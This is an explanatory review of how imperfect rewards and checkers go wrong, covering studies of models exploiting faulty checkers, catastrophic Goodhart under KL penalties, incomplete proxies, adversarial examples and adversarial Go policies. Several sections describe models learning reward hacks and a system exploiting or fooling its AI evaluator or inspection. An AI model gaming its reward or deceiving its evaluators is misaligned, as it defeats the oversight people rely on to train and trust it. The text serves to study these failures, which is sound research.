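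The equation is also relevant to the other two tests. If *p* starts at zero it stays there, so training of this kind can't create an answer that the model would never have given. When *p* is tiny, the factor *p*<sup>2</sup> makes growth extremely slow at first. With *J* below zero, a wrong answer that starts at one in a million takes about 1,000 times as long to start growing quickly as one that starts at one in a thousand.

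*J* is an average over all wrong answers, so a checker with a good *J* might still accept one particular kind of wrong answer every time.

### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers with this defect. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and an accurate checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy improved but stalled at a lower level. With "python", it fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write text that looked like computer code and end it with an arbitrary number.

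The optimiser favours the failure here, even though a right answer and an answer containing "python" earn the same reward. The model can write "python" every time, while a real attempt at the sum succeeds only one time in five at the start, so writing "python" earns a much higher average reward. The second test, applied to a training process, is therefore whether the model could pick up some habit that earns more on average than doing the task properly. The checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to this. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, and halving the accepted range, so that it lay on only one side of the right answer, made the final result worse.

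To find out what separates a stall from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases in place of the single word. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with bad answers and to a stall if they went with good ones. Rarer phrases that went with bad answers disappeared. The checker would have rewarded them every time, but the model dropped them before it had learned that they were rewarded, so these errors failed the third test. All the phrases came from a pool that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a one-in-a-million phrase.

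A real test suite gave a much milder result. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks. Some runs earned rewards for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the others for passing a different set of about 100 per task. Zhang examined all 2,821 suspect programs that earned a reward from the original tests and found that about 48% were wrong. Yet the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, or when training continued to 800. The two groups of runs finished 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, the share stayed flat in one and fell in the other.

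The likely reason is that these errors don't generalise. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next, and it earns no more reward than a correct program would. The untrained models were already writing the same wrong programs, which suggests that training only kept rewarding existing mistakes. Zhang's claims cover only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs, and a more capable model might discover a general trick that these ones missed.

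Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and also concluded that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. Errors that a model can reliably trigger may ruin training even if they are rare at the start. How soon a model finds them varies widely. In one of the studies, researchers planted eight biases in an automated judge. The trained models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

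### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

If only some scoring errors are dangerous, it would be useful to recognise them in advance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted errors by their effect on training. In their simplest setting, each possible output *y* has a logit, a number that rises and falls with the output's probability, and training changes it at the rate

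$$\pi(y)\,\bigl[r(y)-\bar r\,\bigr],$$

where π(*y*) is the output's current probability, *r*(*y*) is its proxy reward and *r̄* is the average proxy reward at that moment. An output gains ground if it scores above the average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

A proxy makes one kind of benign error when it overrates a bad output but still scores it below the average. Training makes that output less likely, and because the average never falls during training, it never starts to favour the output. The exception is an output so similar to a high-scoring one that training makes both more likely.

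The other benign kind of error is one on an output that is very improbable to begin with. Shang and colleagues proved that if the mis-scored outputs are rare enough, training on the proxy and training on the true reward give nearly the same model up to a chosen time. How rare they must be depends on that time. In the simplest setting, each extra unit of training time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000. The guarantee therefore covers a rare failure only for a short training run, and the failure could still be amplified in a longer one.

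Some reward errors help by keeping training from stalling on a mediocre output. When an excellent output is rare and a mediocre one is common, training with accurate rewards may put nearly all the probability on the mediocre output and then stall, since there is little left to compare it with. In one simulation, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and training got stuck at the mediocre output for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1 as well, training went straight to the best one. They also proved that the delay with accurate rewards can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

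An error is harmful if it gives a bad output a higher score than the best output. An error that gives a bad output a middling score can also do harm if that output is common, because training may stall there.

The trap also matters for safety. By the same theorem, if the rare, top-scoring output is a failure and the common output that scores slightly less is a good one, training settles on the good output and may take an extremely long time to reach the failure. Best-of-n has no such trap and would pick the failure given enough drafts. Whether a failure passes the third test can therefore depend on the kind of search, even when the score is the same.

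The theory assumes a much simpler model than a neural network, exact calculation of each training step, and a single prompt. Some parts of it held up better than others in practice. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to obey two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one if it got half marks for obeying either, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. There were exceptions where half marks worked better.

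They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and tried to predict which reward model would bring the largest true improvement. The usual measure counts how often a reward model ranks the best of several answers first. Some mistakes should be benign because the bad answers still score below average. Ignoring these usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't reliably help. Sorting errors this way explains why some are harmless, but it is not yet a dependable way to certify a reward model.

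### When fooling the evaluator pays

Many plans for AI safety use one AI system to train or check another. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI assumed that the evaluating system has weaknesses and asked when the main system would exploit them. Its answer combines two of the tests. The main system needs an incentive, which depends on whether the evaluator's verdict affects its score. It also needs the ability, which depends on its computing power, what it knows about the evaluator and how many attempts it gets.

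The essay rates the incentive to exploit the reward model as high in RLHF, where that model supplies the training signal. Any output that fools the reward model gets a higher reward, so training optimises partly for exploiting it. The main system doesn't need goals of its own for this to happen, because the training process finds the exploits.

Imitation learning, which trains a system to match human examples, gets a low rating for incentive because fooling an evaluator brings no reward. A method in which a system answers hard questions by putting easier ones to copies of itself also gets a low rating. The system does better by avoiding questions that its copies would get wrong, so optimisation steers away from failures. The essay still rates this method's overall risk as medium, because a system is well placed to trigger weaknesses that it shares with its copies. The researchers based these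 ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

An evaluator that only inspects the finished system creates no direct incentive to fool it. A system that expected inspection and had long-term aims might still try, but it would have to succeed without practice and without knowing exactly what the test was. The larger worry is that a laboratory is unlikely to abandon an expensive system because of one failed inspection, and will probably adjust the training and try again. If each inspection independently misses 5% of unsafe systems, and a laboratory keeps producing unsafe versions until one passes, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 64%.

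## What happens when the score is occasionally wrong

A score can be right on average and still mislead anyone who acts on its highest value. Suppose a firm scores a thousand drafts, and some scores are a little too high and others a little too low. The draft with the top score is probably one that the scorer overrated. This happens even when the scorer is unbiased and nobody is trying to fool it.

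### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest case, there are three options, all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors would average zero over many repetitions, and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options the average disappointment is about 2.0, and with a million it is about 4.9.

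The average disappointment can't be negative, whatever the options are worth. Write *V* for an option's true value and *S* for its unbiased estimate. Let *w* be the option with the highest estimate, which depends on how the errors fall, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then

$$E[S_w]\;\ge\;E[S_b]\;=\;V_b\;\ge\;E[V_w].$$

The first step holds because *w* has the highest estimate, the second because the estimate of *b* is unbiased, and the last because no option is worth more than the best one. The errors don't have to be independent or equally large.

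The size of the disappointment depends on how much the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the spacing measured in standard deviations of the estimates:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
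| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Because of a simulation error, the original 2006 paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2. The curse fades much more slowly as the gap grows than the paper reported.

The table also shows that the curse distorts expectations more than choices. With a gap of 1, taking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. Taking the highest estimate is therefore still a good way to choose, but that estimate overstates how well the choice will turn out.

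Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts from a view of how much options of this kind usually vary, and pulls each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how unreliable it is. If true values are normal with mean zero and variance σ<sub>*V*</sub><sup>2</sup>, and errors are independent and normal with variance σ<sub>*X*</sub><sup>2</sup>, the corrected estimate is

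$$E[V\mid S]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,S.$$

This correction lowers the forecasts without changing the ranking when every estimate is equally reliable, but it can change the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 5 with an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 2.5, while an estimate of 6 with an error standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.6, so the option with the lower estimate is the better choice. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this type in simulations and on real data at Meta. It removed more bias than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

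But the correction requires the analyst to know which estimates are unreliable. If the scorer greatly overrates a few options and nobody can tell which, those options keep their high scores.

### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

Suppose the true values of drafts follow the standard normal distribution, and there are two scorers. The noisy scorer adds an independent standard normal error to every draft's true value. The glitchy scorer returns the true value, except that for one draft in a million it adds a random number between 0 and 1,000,000.

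The glitchy scorer is better by the usual measure, with an average error of 0.5 against 0.8 for the noisy scorer. A test on 1,000 drafts would find no error 99.9% of the time. (Subtracting 0.5 from all its scores would make it unbiased without changing any ranking.) The table gives the average true value of the highest-scoring draft.

| Drafts | Noisy scorer | Glitchy scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
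| 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.7 | 0.0002 |

With the noisy scorer, the best of a million drafts scores about 6.9, and half of that reflects real quality. The score badly overstates how good the draft is, but choosing from more drafts still yields a better one. With the glitchy scorer, selection works better at first, then stops working as the number of drafts grows. Ten million drafts include about ten glitches, and the draft with the largest glitch gets the top score regardless of its quality, so on average it is no better than a draft picked at random.

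The noisy scorer avoids this because, under a normal distribution, one very large deviation is much less likely than two moderate ones. A score of 6.9 could come from a worthless draft with an error of 6.9, or from a draft worth 3.45 with an error of 3.45. The second combination is about 150,000 times as likely.

The gain vanishes altogether only if the large errors also vary widely in size. If each glitch added exactly 100, the ten glitched drafts would get the same bonus, and the best of the ten would win. It would be worth about 1.5 on average, and drawing more drafts would raise that average.

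### Light and heavy tails under a KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as *x* grows, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential e<sup>−*tx*</sup> with *t* above zero. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which that chance falls like 1/*x*<sup>3</sup> is heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when the reward is the true value plus an error, this difference largely decides whether a KL penalty can protect the true value.

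If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some optimised system reaches the target within the limit. To prove this, we choose a high threshold *t*, raise the probability of rewards above *t* to *c*/*t* for some constant *c*, and leave everything else in its old proportions. This adds at least about *c* to the average reward, because a gain of at least *t* occurs with probability *c*/*t*. With a heavy tail, rewards above *t* were already common enough that the KL divergence needed to reach this probability shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

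Setting *c* to 10 gives the following costs for a heavy tail of 1/*x*<sup>3</sup> and a light tail of e<sup>−*x*</sup>:

| Threshold *t* | How often the optimised system exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed system behaves almost exactly like the base model, apart from one output in 100,000 with an enormous reward. If the enormous rewards come from scoring errors, and true value is light-tailed, the average true value barely exceeds the base model's. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart. With a light tail, the same trick takes a KL divergence of about ten nats however high the threshold, so a tighter KL limit does reduce the reward a system can gain.

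They also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. The results are similar for an optimiser that picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true value falls back to the base level if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, but grows without limit if the error is independent of true value and its tail is light enough.

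The heavy-tail result shows that bad systems exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find them. The researchers think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, and true value might grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence near a fixed target. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how severe the exploited errors are. With the divergence fixed, it can raise its reward by exploiting more severe errors in exchange for lower-quality ordinary answers. Once the reward is large, the system loses very little by giving up quality. This argument about incentives is plausible but has not been proved.

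Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so capped rewards would penalise a trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### What the tails of two reward models look like

The researchers scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 pieces of text written by Meta's language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's rewards on random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on Llama's text. Starling's rewards on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

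Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string they found had a reward of 2.24, only about 1.9 above Llama's average, and Llama's probability of writing it is about e<sup>−1,340</sup>. A system that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. Picking higher-scoring ordinary texts would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

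These results are fairly reassuring about Starling and this particular search, but they are much weaker evidence about rare errors in general. If one text in a million had a wildly wrong reward, a sample of 16,000 texts would have only a 1.6% chance of including one, so the plots would usually still look normal. The researchers note that there are more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings and that a stronger search might find higher rewards.

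The theorem that guarantees good results when tails are light also requires the error to be independent of true value, and the researchers doubt that this holds for real reward models. Other experiments have found that true quality falls when training heavily optimises a learned reward. Since the rewards the researchers measured looked light-tailed, they think the likely explanation is that error and true value are dependent. For example, texts with high errors may also have features that people dislike.

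### Three outputs and one bad surprise

A reward can also fail without any extreme values. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with only three possible outputs. Each has a true acceptability, the probability that it meets the standard users want. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

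| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward is good on the base distribution, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88 and it ranks the two common outputs correctly. But it scores the rare output C, the worst of the three, 0.02 higher than A.

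As before, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β weights each output by e<sup>reward/β</sup>. At β = 0.01, for instance, the reward gap of 0.02 makes C gain on A by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. Working this out for several penalties gives:

| β | Share of C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
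| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Light optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which raises average acceptability to a peak of about 0.86 near β = 0.035. After that, almost no B is left, so further optimisation can only turn A into C. Acceptability falls below its starting level when β drops below about 0.0083. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

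A limit of ten nats would have no effect here. The base produces C 2% of the time, so even a system that always produced C would diverge from it by only ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The theorems about light tails don't help either, because the favourable one assumes that true value has no upper limit. All the values here lie between 0 and 1, so nothing is heavy-tailed, but there is also no better output for a stronger search to find.

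Gans mainly argues that when goals may change, it is better to leave the base model unchanged and choose among its outputs at the time of use. Someone with a different goal or a better score can then still select different outputs from the same model. This approach doesn't protect anyone who keeps using the same faulty reward, since best-of-100 would pick C 87% of the time and average acceptability would be 0.47.

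### What a low average error guarantees

Developers usually judge a score by its average error on a sample of ordinary cases. Whether a low average error is enough depends on how far the search can move away from those cases.

Let ε be the average size of the error under the base distribution, and suppose a search can make no option more than *C* times as likely. By the same reasoning that limits failure probabilities, the average error after optimisation is at most *C*ε. If the search reaches the highest average score possible under this restriction, the earlier argument about errors with a known limit shows that its average true value is within 2*C*ε of the best it could have reached. If *C* is 1,000 and the average error is 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.2. For any fixed *C*, a low enough average error keeps this loss small.

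Without a limit on *C*, no average error above zero is low enough to rule out failure by itself. If a worthless option with a base probability of ε mistakenly gets the top score, the mistake adds only ε to the average error, yet a strong enough search will choose that option every time. A KL limit doesn't solve the problem either, because ten nats are enough to raise an option's probability from one in a million to 76%.

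The guarantee holds again if every option has some minimum base probability. An error of size 1 on an option with base probability *p* adds *p* to the average, so an average error below *p* rules out such an error. This helps when there are only a few options, but not with language, because any particular long text is extremely improbable. The string that the search found for Starling has a probability of about one in 10<sup>582</sup> under Llama. Ruling out an error of size 1 on it would require an average error below 10<sup>−582</sup>, which no test could establish.

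Unbiased scores don't guarantee good results either, even when their errors are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which true value is standard normal and the scorer is exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1. For options in between, it adds a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, so the average error is zero at every true value. Only about 8 options in 10<sup>24</sup> are worth 10 or more, but about 4 in 10 million are worth between −1 and 1 and score 10 or more because of the error. Almost every option that scores 10 or more is therefore one of these, and they are worth 0.57 on average.

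The paper gives the average true value as zero in the limit of very high scores, but the limit is 1. Among the middling options, those worth nearly 1 need slightly less luck to reach a high score, so as the required score rises, they eventually make up almost all of the middling options that reach it. The example still works, because about one option in six is worth at least 1 before any selection, so even unlimited selection gains very little. With independent normal errors, true value would keep growing as selection increased.

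### When the score leaves something out

A score can also be wrong because it leaves out things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a system that optimises some of the things people care about and ignores the rest. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point getting more of one means having less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

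Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. The designers optimise only revenue and the quality of engagement, because those are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, for a total of 16, and none of the four can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four stand at 5. The system keeps going because revenue and engagement, the two measured attributes, can still grow. It ends with those two at about 7.1 each, the others at zero, and a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

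The ending follows from a general theorem. If the optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

This need not be bad, since the omitted attributes might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy must do harm. Their condition is that, for any level of true value, the set of states that resources allow and that reach at least that level is compact, ignoring the attributes' lower limits. Compact here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, gains in other attributes can't compensate people for endless losses in one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the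 condition holds exactly when any incomplete proxy can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition misses what makes proxies fail. He uses a world with only two good things, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, resources limit 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> to at most 20, and neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty.

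Compactness holds in this world, but whether the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if each attribute starts at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if each starts at 2. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it cannot fall below zero. Neth finds the condition too weak in this respect.

He also finds it too strong, because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit. Suppose we map true value onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, though the same proxy still leads to the same poor state. This objection seems right in practice, since a disaster can be serious without being infinitely bad.

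Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Since the optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, the final state must then be worse than the starting one. In the example, the condition correctly holds from a start of 3 each and fails from a start of 2 each. It requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so it works whether or not value has a lower limit.

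Actual Balance, however, comes close to assuming its conclusion. Anyone who grants that losing all beauty would be worse than the present has already granted most of what Neth wants to prove. The condition is still useful in practice, because an engineer can ask of each thing the score leaves out whether losing it entirely would outweigh any gain in the things the score measures.

Neth also separates two kinds of loss. Maximising happiness alone falls about 2.4 short of the best attainable state, so it would be worth giving up as much as that to find and use the true measure. Compared with the starting point, maximising happiness alone loses 1.75 from a start of 3 each but gains 0.25 from a start of 2 each, so a proxy can be worth using even when it is far from ideal.

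All these results describe where optimisation ends up, not how fast it gets there. A weak search may stop while optimising the proxy is still doing good, as the recommendation system would if it stopped at a total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people could reach the best state by repeatedly changing which attributes the proxy includes, if the system holds all the others constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when true value starts to fall. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to see when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

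## How close failures lie to ordinary inputs

Best-of-n finds a failure only if one appears among its draws. Many other searches start from an ordinary input and change it step by step, so their success depends on how far that input is from the nearest failure. When an input consists of thousands of numbers, that distance can be very short even if failures are extremely rare.

Suppose a machine takes 10,000 independent readings, each normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The machine fails if the average reading exceeds 0.0475σ. High and low readings mostly cancel out, so the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01σ, and the machine fails about one time in a million. But someone who can adjust every reading could typically make it fail by raising each one by 0.0475σ, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation in a single reading.

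The distance between two inputs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their readings. The attacker moves the input by 4.75σ, while two random inputs are about 141σ apart. This is because random inputs lie close to a sphere of radius 100σ, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on a sphere in many dimensions are nearly always about √2 times the radius apart. The attacker's smaller change causes a failure because it goes entirely in the direction that leads to one, while random variation is spread over 10,000 directions, with very little in that one.

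### The isoperimetric bound

The machine looks badly designed, but no other design with the same failure probability would keep failures further from a typical input. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied to image classifiers. Let every coordinate of an input *x* be normal with standard deviation σ, let *E* be a failure set with a probability *p* below one half, and let *d*(*x*, *E*) be the distance from *x* to the nearest failure. Then

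$$P\bigl(d(x,E)\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\bigr)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2},$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, so that Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most *t*. In words, at least half of all inputs lie within −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) of a failure. (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is negative when *p* is below one half, so the distance is positive.) The failure set can have any shape. The typical distance is greatest when a flat boundary separates failures from everything else, as it does for the machine.

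| Failure probability | At least half of inputs lie within | Share of the distance between two random inputs in 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 2.33σ | 1.6% |
| One in a thousand | 3.09σ | 2.2% |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 3.4% |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 4.2% |
| One in a trillion | 7.03σ | 5.0% |

Making failures a million times rarer, from one in a million to one in a trillion, increases their distance from a typical input by less than half. For very small *p*, the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits of selection needed to make failure certain. The inequality guarantees that at least half of inputs lie within this distance of a failure. The rest are not much safer, because the general form of the inequality guarantees that about 98% of inputs lie within a distance only 2σ greater.

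The distance between ordinary inputs grows with the number of dimensions, while the bound stays the same. With only three readings, two random inputs are typically a little over 2σ apart, so a failure 4.75σ away is far by comparison. With 10,000 readings, 4.75σ is tiny compared with the distance between two random inputs.

The bound also assumes that the search can move in any direction. If the attacker controls only 100 of the machine's 10,000 readings, each must rise by 4.75σ, which anyone checking the readings would notice. Restricting what an attacker can change may therefore protect a system better than making its failures rarer.

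The theorem covers typical inputs but not every input. Suppose the failures are all the points more than about 103.4σ from the centre, which again have a probability of about one in a million. A typical input is 3.4σ from a failure, but an input at the exact centre is 103.4σ from one. The theorem also guarantees only that a nearby failure exists, not that a given search can find it.

### Two spheres

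An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant change. By 2018, researchers could produce such examples for most image classifiers but did not agree on why they existed. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether the geometry of high-dimensional space could be the reason.

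Their task used two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A classifier receives a point and has to decide which sphere it is on. Measuring the distance from the centre is enough to classify every point correctly. The researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

They then searched for errors by starting from random points on the inner sphere and moving only along its surface, so every point they tried was a valid input with a known correct answer. The nearest errors they found were, on average, 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the same sphere was 1.25 apart. The network's errors were too rare to appear in 20 million random trials, yet they lay close to ordinary points.

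Gilmer and colleagues proved a version of the isoperimetric bound for this task. In *n* dimensions, a classifier that gets a share *p* of the inner sphere wrong has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

At an error rate of one in 10 million, the bound is 0.23, so errors at 0.18 are not much closer than they have to be. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three different designs. In every network whose errors were frequent enough to count, the errors were about as far away as the bound allows.

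One of the three designs could represent the perfect solution. Its boundary between the spheres is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes, and it makes no errors if every axis has a length between the two radii. It found such a boundary when trained on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it also made no errors in 10 million random trials per sphere, but most of the axes had lengths outside that range. (The paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another, and estimates the error rate as 10<sup>−20</sup> and as 10<sup>−11</sup>.) A typical point mixes all the axes, so the mistakes on different axes cancel out, but a search can pick a point that lies mostly along one bad axis, where they don't.

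In another run, the researchers started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss, which training minimises, continued to fall, but after 1,000 steps a search could find errors again. This was possible because such rare errors contribute almost nothing to the average.

### Noise and adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues applied the argument to images. They added random noise to an image, measured how often a classifier mislabelled the noisy versions, and compared this rate with the distance from the original to the nearest error a search could find. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each number that makes up the image, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers,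 so this noise moves it by about 5.54, which is 24 times as far.

For several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the nearest errors lay roughly where they would if the boundary were flat. Noise that moved one photograph a distance of about 31 made the classifier label it a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. With a flat boundary, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples can be explained without any strange property of neural networks, because the classifiers' errors in random noise already imply errors very close to the original image.

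This makes it hard to push the errors further away. By the same formula, doubling the distance from 2.33σ requires cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to about one in 600,000. Adversarial training does increase the distance, by searching for altered inputs that the model gets wrong and training the model to get them right. Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it helped with noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

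The bound is much weaker for real pictures, though, because they do not fill space evenly. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by constructing a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 from a digit on average. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a set of errors at the end of a long direction can be far from most digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry required, so its errors could be moved farther away without becoming rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also judges that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

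*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) shows how to turn a very accurate classifier into one with guaranteed resistance to small changes in its input. On the spheres task, the guarantee covers somewhat smaller changes than the best possible classifier could withstand. A low error rate is therefore useful, but a classifier may need further work before it can withstand a search for inputs it gets wrong.

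### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable system would still have such failures, because the best programs are far stronger than people and the rules limit what an opponent can do. In Go, a failure is near if an opponent can reach it from the start of a normal game with legal moves, since distance in the sense used for images means little there.

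In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it explores. The researchers trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without exploration, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It relied on KataGo ending the game too early, so the researchers patched KataGo to block that mistake and trained a new adversary, using less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without exploration. It also won 95.7% when the patched KataGo used 4,096 visits, at which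 they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, it won more than 97% at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large ring-shaped groups of its own stones and lets the adversary capture them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays high for many moves after its position has become hopeless. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help. KataGo's training against itself had not removed this mistake, which an opponent looking for it could cause in nearly every game.

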